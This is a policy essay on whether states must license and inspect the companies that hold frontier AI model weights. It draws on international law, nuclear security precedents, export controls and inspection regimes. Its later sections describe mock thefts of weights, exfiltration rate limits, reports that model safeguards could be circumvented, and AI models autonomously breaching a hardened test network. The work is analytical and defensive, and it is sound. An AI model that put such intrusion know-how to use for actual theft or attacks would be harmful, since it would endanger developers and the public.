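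Compensation is the more serious difficulty. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. A state cannot defend itself against such a charge by proving that its best efforts would have failed. But the Court awarded no compensation, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that proper efforts would have prevented the massacre. After a theft of model weights, the injured state would have to show that an inspection would have found the weakness, that the company would have repaired it in time, and that the repair would have stopped the thief. It might therefore win only a declaration that the host state broke the law.

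Models with published weights complicate the claim further. If anyone could download an equally capable model, the theft made little difference to the attacker. The host state could also ask why it must protect one company's weights when governments everywhere allow other companies to give theirs away. The best reply is that the duty depends on the danger, so it requires action only for models that can do significantly more harm than those already publicly available. A government that cannot say which models these are will struggle to defend its choice of which developers to inspect.

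### What governments say about cyberspace

A theft of model weights will often be a cyber operation, and many governments have explained how they think due diligence applies to such operations. Lawyers usually start with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of experts wrote under the sponsorship of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Liu's *The due diligence doctrine under Tallinn Manual 2.0* calls it perhaps the authoritative statement of the law in this field. Under Rule 6 of the Manual, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing cyber operations from its territory that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them.

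The experts unanimously considered this a binding obligation, but they understood it as a duty to stop harmful operations that a state knows or should know about. They declined to find a duty to take general preventive measures or to monitor networks, and the host state's lawyers would certainly quote them.

Governments disagree even about the part on which the experts were unanimous. Most of the positions below come from the Cyber Law Toolkit. New Zealand's comes from *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025), which replaced a 2020 text without changing the country's view on this point.

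| Government | Year | Does due diligence bind states in cyberspace? | What it expects of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2021 | It has not found the practice that would support a general obligation | Reasonable steps once another party notifies it of harmful activity |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | Too little state practice for a customary rule | Practicable steps within its capacity |
| Israel | 2020 | No, only a voluntary norm at present | Voluntary cooperation, for example between emergency response teams |
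| New Zealand | 2025 | "Not yet convinced" | A proportionate response to credible notifications; no duty to monitor all activity |
| Canada | 2022 | Still studying the question | Feasible steps against activity it knows about |
| Netherlands | 2019 | Yes, as an obligation in its own right | Action on activity it knows or should know about |
| Norway | 2021 | Yes | Available measures to end an operation; no duty to monitor all activity |
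| Costa Rica | 2023 | Yes | Reasonable vigilance over networks; no general monitoring |
| Austria | 2024 | Yes | A minimum capacity to act; no constant monitoring |
| African Union | 2024 | Yes | Feasible measures against acts it knows or should know about |

France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland also consider the duty binding. China's 2021 paper says that no country shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests, but does not discuss what supervision this requires.

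The disagreement has not narrowed much since. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, recount four years of cyber security talks among all United Nations members and note that the final report of 2025 recorded diverse views on due diligence. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, still lists due diligence among the rules that apply to cyberspace. It counts over 100 states that have published positions, alone or in groups, on international law in cyberspace, though not all of them endorse a binding duty of diligence.

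Almost everyone who discusses monitoring rejects it, including governments that accept the duty. But like the United Nations experts of 2021, they have in mind monitoring all cyber activity, not a few known companies. Israel, explaining its own scepticism, accepted that due diligence seems useful in environmental law, where the state typically controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, as when it regulates a polluting power plant. It contrasted this with cyberspace, which is mostly private and decentralised. A frontier developer is also private, but it resembles the power plant in most other respects. It has an address and a management, and the government knows what it makes.

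Ireland's position also leaves room for prevention. The Irish government expects a state to take reasonable measures once it is aware of an identifiable risk, but not to watch everything. However, the risk it describes comes from people who intend to conduct harmful operations, and a careless developer has no such intention.

None of this produces a duty to inspect. It shows only that governments were rejecting something else when they rejected monitoring.

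The American doubts are especially important because the United States is home to several of the leading developers. They are also broader than those of the other sceptical states. The British and New Zealand governments question whether a rule specific to cyberspace exists, while the American government wrote in 2021 that it had not found support for due diligence as a general obligation. Many lawyers accept that a state is not bound by a customary rule if it objected persistently while the rule was forming. To rely on this exception, the United States would have to show that it had objected early and consistently enough, and it could not easily use its doubts about cyberspace to escape the older duty of prevention.

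New Zealand would also limit any binding duty to malicious activity that a state actually knows about, which favours a regulator that never checks. Most states that accept the duty reject that limit and also hold a government responsible for activity it should have known about.

### A duty to the state's own people

Human rights law imposes a firmer duty to monitor. As Coco and Dias explain, a state must protect people within its jurisdiction from foreseeable violations by private companies. For the right to life, it must actively monitor and seek information about possible violations, then investigate and punish them. That duty would seem to cover a model that could help someone kill many people, whoever trained it.

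The duty covers only people within the state's "jurisdiction". That clearly includes its own residents, who may be among a thief's victims, but patients in a foreign hospital are harder to include. Oyarzábal reports that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad, though the legal basis for that expectation remains disputed. The duty therefore gives residents a reason to demand inspections from their own government, but gives a foreign government a much weaker basis for demanding them.

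### How a treaty or resolution could settle it

The United Nations Security Council has already required every state to guard dangerous things. In April 2004, soon after the exposure of a nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, it unanimously adopted resolution 1540. The resolution addresses the risk that terrorists or other private groups might acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, which allows it to bind all member states whether or not they agree.

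Resolution 1540 removes most of the doubts discussed above. States must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective" laws against the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups. They must also develop and maintain "appropriate effective" measures to account for and secure related materials in production, use, storage and transport. The materials can belong to a private company, and the rule exists because a thief might misuse them, so a state cannot use the company's private status or the thief's decision as a defence. The resolution also requires export controls with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

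The resolution has weaknesses as a model. The Council did not define "appropriate effective", and states differ widely in how they have carried it out. A Council committee collects their reports and compares them with a long list of measures, but it cannot inspect a factory or fine anyone.

Resolution 1540 might already cover some model weights. Its definition of related materials includes technology that could help someone design or produce one of the listed weapons, but only if that technology is covered by a multilateral agreement or a national control list. The United States added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to its export control list in January 2025, then announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. While such a listing is in force, a lawyer could argue that the resolution requires the state to secure those weights. The argument is weak, because the Council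 was thinking of centrifuge parts and chemical precursors, and a state could avoid the duty by changing its list.

A treaty could define the duty more exactly. The 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires each party to set up a regime against theft and to designate a public body, called a competent authority, to carry it out. Parties must also apply the amendment's principles, which include licensing, inspection and effective sanctions, as far as is reasonable and practicable. A clause on model weights could closely follow the amendment, with a threshold to identify the models it covers.

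Agreements and proposals specific to AI contain some of these elements. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires each party to have independent oversight mechanisms with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. But it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves each party considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more demanding treaty, under which developers that train models above a certain amount of computing would have to undergo information security audits. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. Later in 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft agreement that focuses instead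 on limiting what anyone may train, with national prohibitions and international checks on chips.

These texts would face an existing division among states. Gronke and Steinbrecher describe one group, including Russia, China and Iran, that wants a new binding instrument on cyber security, and another, including Australia and Japan, that considers existing law sufficient. Governments in the second group may fear that a new treaty would imply that no duty exists without it. Drafters could state in the preamble that the treaty gives effect to obligations states already have. A Security Council resolution would avoid lengthy ratification, but the United States and China would each have to support it or at least abstain, since either can veto it.

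### What holds now and what needs a treaty

The duty is strongest once a government knows of a specific threat. If it learns that someone on its territory is stealing model weights to attack another country, or using stolen ones to do so, it must take reasonable steps to stop them. It should also warn the intended victim if it can. Most governments that have published a view regard this as law. The United States and New Zealand expect similar conduct after a credible notification, although neither accepts that there is a binding general rule.

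A state's legal position is also weak if its regulator discovers that a developer has left an exceptionally dangerous model badly exposed, but the regulator does nothing. The customary duty of prevention probably covers that case, even though the 2001 articles don't. After a disaster, a court would find it difficult to accept that a government with full power over the company and knowledge of the fault had no duty to its neighbours to try to prevent the harm.

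It is less certain whether the state must actively look for such faults. There is a good argument that it must, because the companies are few, the harm could be severe and irreversible, and other governments cannot inspect in the host state's place. But this argument extends rulings about the environment to a new field, contrary to the stated view of the country where much of the industry is based.

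Without a treaty or a resolution, no state can insist that the host state require licences, carry out a minimum number of inspections, impose penalties of a particular size or report regularly. It may also have no court to hear its claim, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. A treaty on model security would therefore need a clause that sends disputes to a court or an arbitral tribunal.

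## What conditions would a licence to hold frontier model weights contain?

A government can license the companies that hold the most dangerous model weights without a treaty. A licensing law makes it illegal to hold the weights without permission, so a company has to declare to the regulator what it has and show that it can guard it before the risk begins. A government could instead pass a general law that orders every developer to keep its weights secure and lets a regulator fine those that don't, but the regulator would then have to find out which companies hold such models and where, and prove that a particular company's security fell short.

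A licence also makes it easier for the state to act. If a company breaks a condition, for example by storing a copy of the weights at a site it never reported, the regulator can suspend the licence without having to show that anyone stole the weights or that the lapse could have led to a theft.

### The nuclear precedent

The closest treaty model is the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the amendment entered into force in May 2016 and has 138 parties.

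Under Fundamental Principle C of the amended treaty, printed in the UK government's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009), each state's framework should include "a system of evaluation and licensing or other procedures to grant authorization". It should also include inspections to verify that operators meet the conditions of their licences, and a means of enforcement, "including effective sanctions". Inspectors can therefore check an operator against its licence, and a failed check can lead to a penalty.

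The principle uses "should", and Article 2A obliges parties to apply it only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". A country with one research reactor can therefore run a smaller system than a country with fifty power stations. A state would find it harder to argue that no inspection was practicable.

Some other principles would also suit AI. Under Principle D, the competent authority needs adequate powers, expertise, money and staff, and effective independence from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Principle E places the prime responsibility for security on the licence holder, so official approval does not relieve the company of its duty. Principle G bases protection on the state's current evaluation of the threat. This makes sense for model weights too, because a government may know things about foreign intelligence services that a company does not.

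The comparison has limits. An operator can weigh its uranium to check whether any is missing, and the treaty aims to recover stolen material, but neither helps much with a copied file. A regulator of model weights therefore has to concentrate on who can access them. Repeating the treaty's exclusion of military material in a licensing law would also be risky, because a developer might exempt its most dangerous model by running it for a defence ministry.

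### Draft conditions

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued security conditions for data centres that would receive advanced American chips or hold controlled model weights. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which contains these conditions, was part of a larger rule that the government never enforced, but it shows what officials thought they could ask for. The licence conditions below draw on the supplement and on the nuclear principles.

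| Condition | What the company must do | What the state can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | List every site and storage system that holds the full weights, and everyone who can read them | Where to send inspectors, and whether access is spreading |
| Responsible officer | Name a senior person who can stop a transfer | Who had authority when something failed |
| Approved security plan | Describe its defences and the attackers they should withstand | Any gap between the plan and practice |
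| Notice of material changes | Report new sites, operators and routes of access in advance | A new risk before it begins |
| Breach reports | Report a suspected theft within a day and a failed safeguard within a week | Incidents that the company might prefer to hide |
| Entry and testing | Admit inspectors, without warning if they wish, and let them simulate attacks | Whether the defences work |
| Renewal at a threshold | Apply again before it holds a significantly more capable model | Whether security has kept up with the danger |

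If the register listed every copy of the weights, it would be out of date within minutes, because a popular model runs on many machines at once and software loads and deletes copies all day. A list of sites, storage systems and people with access would stay accurate for longer and give an inspector more information. Whatever the register lists, inspectors would have to search network records for copies that the company left out.

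BIS's conditions address this partly by limiting how fast data can leave. Every interface that gives access to the weights, even indirectly, needs a maximum output rate suited to its purpose. An interface through which the whole model could leak in six months or less may offer only a narrow, well-defined set of functions, which the company must review and secure against extraction. For example, a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, and a thief copying it at 130 kilobytes a second would need about six months. A limit like this gives the company time to notice a theft, and an inspector can check the number.

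The licence also has to define "material change", or the company will decide for itself what counts. The definition could include a new site, a new landlord or owner, and any new way for a person or program to read the full weights. It should leave out routine software updates, because an authority that receives hundreds of notices a week will stop reading them.

The licence has to require its holder to report a theft quickly. The amended nuclear treaty requires a state to take appropriate steps to inform other affected states of a theft as soon as possible, which it can do only if it knows of the theft. BIS allowed 30 days to report the theft of chips in transit, which would be far too long for model weights.

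A threshold based on training computation is useful because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Tests of dangerous abilities are better evidence, but nobody can run them until training is at least partly done, and by then the weights are already on a server. A licensing scheme could use planned computation to determine when a company must first apply, and test results to determine when it must strengthen its security and renew.

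### Moving weights to a new data centre

Suppose a licensed developer keeps the weights of its best model at two sites and wants to move one copy to a third, in a building that another company runs. Its licence requires 60 days' notice of the move. The developer tells the authority the building's address and operator, who will have access to the machines, and how it will transfer the weights.

The authority compares the notice with the approved security plan, which allows the weights only on machines that no other customer uses, in rooms that only vetted staff may enter alone. An inspector visits before the weights arrive. The machines comply, but the building's unvetted maintenance technicians have keys to the server room. The authority allows the move on condition that the developer's own staff escort the technicians. The inspector returns to check that they do.

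The developer then encrypts the weights, sends them to the new site and sends the key separately. At both ends it calculates a digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, and the authority enters the number in the register. Moving a file means copying it, so the developer must also delete the old copy, which could otherwise be stolen. The inspector checks the old machines and their backups.

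If the developer had skipped the notice, it would have broken its licence on the day of the transfer, and the authority could have ordered it to delete the new copy even though no harm had resulted. Under a general duty to keep weights secure, officials might not have heard of the third site until after a theft, and would then have had to argue about whether a few unvetted technicians made the company's security unreasonable.

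The licence could limit storage abroad to countries that have agreed to joint inspections, since the home authority has no right to enter sites in other countries.

### Export controls as licensing by destination

An export control is a licence requirement that depends on where something goes and who receives it. In its January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) required a licence to send certain model weights to any other country. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the requirement covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold could rise as published models improved, because the rule exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. The control therefore applied only to models that an attacker couldn't replace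 with a free download.

BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to any recipient headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in these 19 places could receive weights there without a licence. They could also keep weights in most other countries, though not in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, if the facility met the security conditions in Supplement No. 10. Those conditions required vetted staff and dedicated storage devices. An accredited private assessor had to attest each year that the data centre met a demanding federal security standard. Companies with BIS's special approval for data centres also had to keep records for five years and cooperate with its audits, and they could lose that approval if they broke the rules.

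This came close to a licence to hold weights, but a company that stored its model in the United States, as most American developers do, and shared it with no foreign person needed no export licence, however poor its security. Export controls are meant to prevent a company from sending weights to the wrong recipient, and they do little to prevent theft from a building at home.

The rule had almost no practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although officials had orders not to enforce it. Commerce removed the control on model weights from its regulations only on 19 November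 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For 18 months, then, the United States had a rule on the safekeeping of some model weights but a policy of not enforcing it. If the duty of vigilance applies to AI developers, an unenforced rule like this would count for very little towards meeting it.

In June 2026 Commerce used export controls differently. A letter of 12 June required the developer Anthropic to get a licence before it exported its Mythos and Fable models or gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software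 flaws. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. It withdrew the whole requirement four days later, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

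The letter shows how quickly a government can suspend permission without waiting for harm. Its legal basis was doubtful because BIS had held for years that using software over the internet is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The letter concerned who could use the models and did nothing to protect the weights from theft. Because there were no agreed conditions to enforce, Commerce had few options between leaving the company alone and stopping it altogether.

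### The case against licensing

Because licensing is slow, it would be better to require prior approval for only a few changes, such as a new site, and simple notice for the rest. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS processed applications more slowly amid high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Delay matters more for a frontier model than for a mine, because the model may be out of date after a year's wait for a permit. Delay can even harm security, if a company keeps its weights at a less secure site while it waits for approval to move them. A law could treat silence as consent after a fixed period, but an overworked authority would then fail to exercise vigilance by approving plans that no one had read.

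Officials may also lack the knowledge to judge what they approve. The engineers who could tell a good security plan from a bad one can earn far more at the companies that write the plans. Approving a poor plan may be worse than approving none, because the company stops improving once it has met the conditions and can point to its licence after a theft. The state would also find it hard to claim that it did not know about a weakness described in a plan it had approved. More money would help. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement and related work in the 2026 financial year and has asked for another $215 million for 2027, partly for specialised engineers, but that money is for export controls of every kind.

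BIS would also struggle to meet the nuclear treaty's requirement of independence. It belongs to a department that, as quoted by GAO, justified its retreat from the 2025 rule by the need to "maintain global AI dominance". An authority with that aim will hesitate to suspend a leading developer.

Security conditions can also weaken competition, because they cost much the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million. BIS's conditions for approved data centres included guards or intrusion detection around the clock, annual attestations and a programme against insider threats. An established company can spread those costs, but a new one has to pay them before it earns anything. Large companies will also have more say when officials write the conditions, and may recommend whatever they already do. A high threshold protects most small companies at first, because few of them can afford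 a frontier training run. If training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more of them each year. A threshold that rises with the best published model, like the one BIS adopted, avoids much of this problem.

The power to suspend a company without proof of harm is also open to abuse. A government could use it to punish a developer for its politics or to extract a concession unrelated to security. The law would have to limit the grounds for suspension, require written reasons and allow a fast appeal. Courts would still find it hard to question the judgment of an official who cites secret intelligence.

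Open-weight models pose the deepest problem, because their developers publish the weights and nobody needs to steal them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the gap is about that size, even perfect security delays thieves' access to a given level of capability by a year or two at most.

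None of the 2025 rule's conditions in Supplement No. 10 applied to intentional publication. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes the exclusion of open models to the government's view of their risks and benefits at the time. Oddly, a company could therefore escape every condition by releasing its model to everyone. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on a risk assessment, with wider release only where there is credible evidence that developers can control the risks. A licence could include such a step, but it would then restrict what companies may publish, which is more controversial than requiring them to secure their weights. It also would not bind developers in other countries.

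This objection means that fewer models need a licence, but some still do. Even a year's delay is valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find. During that time, stolen weights would give an attacker something they could not get elsewhere.

### Registration and published plans

A government that finds these objections convincing has less strict options. It could require registration, so that a company must report its models and storage sites to the authority but may go ahead without waiting for an answer. Or it could require each developer to publish a security plan and follow it, as California's legislature chose to do in 2025.

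Registration avoids most of the delay and gives officials less bargaining power. On its own, it would probably not satisfy the duty of vigilance, because a list of addresses does not show whether anyone obeys the rules. It probably could if combined with binding security standards, breach reports, a right of entry and penalties. In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice called for administrative control and vigilance in enforcement, but it did not say that control must always take the form of a permit. Even Principle C accepts "other procedures to grant authorization", although a company that merely registers has not been granted authorization.

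Published plans are weaker because the company writes its own standard and can lower it, unless the law sets a minimum. The plan must also leave out details that would help a thief, so the company may promise strict access control in the public version without revealing that 400 employees can copy the weights. Publication meets the seabed judges' concern that other states might never see a private agreement, but a published promise is neither a law nor an administrative measure. Such a plan could help a state meet the duty only if the regulator received the full version, could check on site that the company followed it, and could punish the company if it did not.

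Even under a strong registration system, the weights may already be at an unsafe site when the inspector first arrives. That risk is tolerable for most models, but prior permission is worth the delay for a model far ahead of anything public, where a single theft could do lasting damage. A government could therefore register all frontier developers and license only those that hold such models. It would need to know when a developer comes to hold one, and the first evidence will usually come from the developer's own tests.

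## What would inspectors have to test, and how often?

Inspectors with a right to enter a developer's building would use it to find out whether a thief could take the model weights. The court rulings on vigilance do not describe what inspectors should do there. They can read the company's account of its defences, check that the defences exist, or stage an attack to see whether the defences work. A staged attack, or performance test, is the most expensive and disruptive method for the company. Governments have used all three methods at nuclear sites, banks and factories, and the results give some idea of what supervising AI developers would require.

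### An inspection from start to finish

A developer might have a licence for one frontier model and store it at two sites. Before the visit, the inspectors read the approved security plan, the register of copies and the company's own test reports, and mark each claim they can check. The plan may state that 40 employees can read the full weights, that two people must approve any transfer, and that an alarm sounds when too much data leaves the storage network.

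Inspectors then interview staff, including the people who run the systems at night, without managers in the room. It helps to ask engineers what they do when a safeguard gets in the way of urgent work. If several describe the same shortcut, it is the company's actual procedure. Employees may have reasons to hide a lapse, so inspectors use interviews mainly to decide where to look.

Inspectors use the access logs to list every account that read the weights in the past 90 days, then compare the list with the register. They look for people who have left the company, people who were never on the register, and automated programs that nobody mentioned. The logs may be incomplete, so one inspector watches an engineer open the weights while a colleague looks for the entry. If no entry appears, the company cannot use the logs to show that nobody has copied the weights.

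In the server rooms, the inspectors check the machines against the register, try the doors and look for backup drives. To check that a camera works, one inspector walks past it while another watches the guard's screen.

For the performance test, a team working for the authority tries to steal the model's weights. The company can replace the weights with a decoy, a file of the same size filled with random numbers and stored behind the same defences. The team starts once from the open internet and once from an ordinary employee's laptop, since a thief may work for the company. Only a few executives know about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real theft. The inspectors record how much of the decoy got out, how long the staff took to notice and what they did next.

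Before leaving, the inspectors tell the company about any weakness a thief could exploit immediately and order a temporary fix, such as disconnecting a server. They then send a written report with the evidence for each fault and a deadline for repairing it. When they return, they repeat the attack that succeeded and try a variation, because the company may have blocked one route and left a similar one open.

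### What the paperwork missed at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke in and reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. According to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, they sang and chanted there until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later.

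The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the defences failed. The alarms worked, but one guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another broke policy by checking with a movable camera, and overlooked the intruders although the camera showed them. Officers who noticed hammering on the outer wall took it for maintenance work. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months.

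Y-12 tested its security equipment, but the testers checked only that each device produced a signal, not that all its features worked. If one broken feature had been working, it would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody at the site could say how long it had been broken.

None of this had affected Y-12's ratings, and senior officials considered it one of the better-performing sites. The contractors that ran and guarded the site assessed their own performance. The federal site office based its quarterly reports on those assessments, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, based its high ratings on the quarterly reports.

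Federal inspectors had also visited in May 2012, two months before the break-in, and correctly found that the systems in place were highly likely to detect intruders. But as the Office of Inspector General noted, they had reviewed only the alarm system, and the security failure was in the guards' response.

Officials also knew about many of the faults from a daily list of degraded equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the outages. Some officials told the investigators that, under a new system of contractor self-governance, they could not press for repairs as long as the contractor had identified a fault and put a stopgap in place. A state that supervised AI developers this way would find it hard to claim vigilance, since it would have known about the faults and given up the means to correct them.

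A developer's paperwork could be just as reassuring. An inspector who only confirms that software monitors access to the model weights has done little more than the Y-12 testers who checked for a signal. To find out whether the monitoring works, the inspector has to set off the alarm and see who responds.

### Matching the test to the attacker

A security system that stops an amateur hacker may not stop an intelligence agency, so inspectors need to know which attacker to imitate. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 also meets the requirements of levels 1 and 2.

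The first three columns of the table below summarise RAND's levels and some of the tests it recommends to companies. The last column suggests what a state inspector could add.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Testing by the company | Inspection by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews | Review of documents |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | External reviews; rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Sample of logs and settings |
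| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Continuous break-in tests; an elite outside team that sees designs and code | Mock theft from an employee's account |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Repeated attempts to extract the weights, with testers who know how intelligence agencies work | Longer mock theft, including physical entry and offers of bribes |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Active search for flaws that nobody has reported | Test with help from national security agencies |

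A model that merits a licence will attract attacks from foreign governments, so its holder probably needs at least SL4. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Others have since begun to write detailed SL5 requirements for data centres, in a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Until companies can meet such requirements, inspectors could check a licence holder's progress towards SL5 but could not reasonably fail it for falling short.

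RAND's researchers intended the levels as guidance for security teams and wrote that they are not a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state agency. They also disagreed about how many people can safely have access to the weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen. An authority that turned the lists into law would be taking sides in unsettled disputes, and companies might implement the listed measures without becoming secure. It would be safer for the licence to specify which attacker a company must be able to stop, and for inspectors to use RAND's lists to plan the inspection.

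RAND also warns that strength in one area does not compensate for weakness in another, so an inspector should not average a company's scores. Even if the company's network security is excellent, a thief can steal an old copy of the weights from a poorly guarded backup server.

### Mock attacks on power plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has staged mock attacks on power plants for decades. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires it to stage one at each plant at least every three years. Mock attackers with laser weapons try to reach enough safety equipment to cause a serious accident, and the plant's own guards try to stop them. The NRC bases the attackers' strength on its official description of the assault that a plant must withstand. Each guard must also take part in a plant-run exercise every year.

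In mock attacks on nuclear plants in the 1990s, attackers exposed significant weaknesses in nearly half of the tests, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry's safety record. Even so, the tests were too easy. A 2003 GAO report on the NRC's oversight of security found that plants had added guards or barriers for the tests, and that the attackers had unrealistic weapons and no training in terrorist tactics. The NRC later brought in a trained attack team and better equipment. Today, if an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant has to put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave.

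The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms that supervisors select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Supervisors can ask for more or fewer tests depending on the risk. Specialists first study which groups would attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those groups for at least 12 weeks on the live systems behind the firm's critical functions. The firm's defenders are not told about the test, which is known only to a small control team inside the firm.

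The tests have no pass mark. After each one, the testers and defenders go through the attack together, the firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses they found, and the supervisor certifies that the test met the rules. The results stay confidential, and the first three-year cycle runs until early 2028, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much the tests improve security.

An authority testing an AI developer could combine the two approaches. Like the NRC, it would send its own attackers. In the EU the firm usually hires the testers, and it may not choose the ones most likely to embarrass it. Like the EU's supervisors, the authority would test live systems and keep the date from the security staff, which would avoid the extra guards that GAO noticed. A surprise test is also less dangerous at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, where armed guards might shoot an intruder they believed to be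 real.

### Whether inspections change behaviour

Even good inspections are worthwhile only if they lead companies to improve. This is hard to study because the most diligent regulators may visit the worst companies most often, which would make inspections look useless. Researchers have twice avoided this problem by using random selection.

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random among employers in dangerous industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms'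 chances of survival.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports less encouraging results from an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator inspected half of 960 industrial plants about twice as often as before, but had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly. The researchers blamed poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

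Neither study shows how many thefts of model weights an inspection would prevent, because injuries and smoke are common enough to count, while a theft may happen once or never. The Gujarat result matters less for choosing which companies to inspect when there are so few developers that the authority can visit them all. It matters more for choosing what to inspect within each company. Inspectors should mostly check the sites and systems that worry them, but they still need a few random checks because a company may learn which ones those are.

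### Attackers who improve between visits

The NRC and the EU both set three years as the longest interval between tests. That interval may suit a threat that changes slowly, but attacks on computer networks have become much cheaper in 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models break into simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) notes that a model first completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network in every completed run, with no human help and no way in planted by the designers.

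GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). At that price, an attacker could make one attempt a day for a year for about $61,000.

The test was easier than a real theft because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A frontier developer has security staff on watch, so the result does not mean that someone could steal its weights for $168. The test does show that original security research, which once required scarce experts, has become cheap. This also affects RAND's scale, because RAND's experts estimated what each class of attacker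 could do in 2024, and a criminal group with a strong model may now belong in a higher class.

An attacker would have to get around the safeguards on OpenAI's models, but nobody controls how people use a model once its weights are published. In 2025, these open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyberattacks. AISI later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the most recent advances. If they do, attackers could have similar abilities without any safeguards long before a three-year cycle ends.

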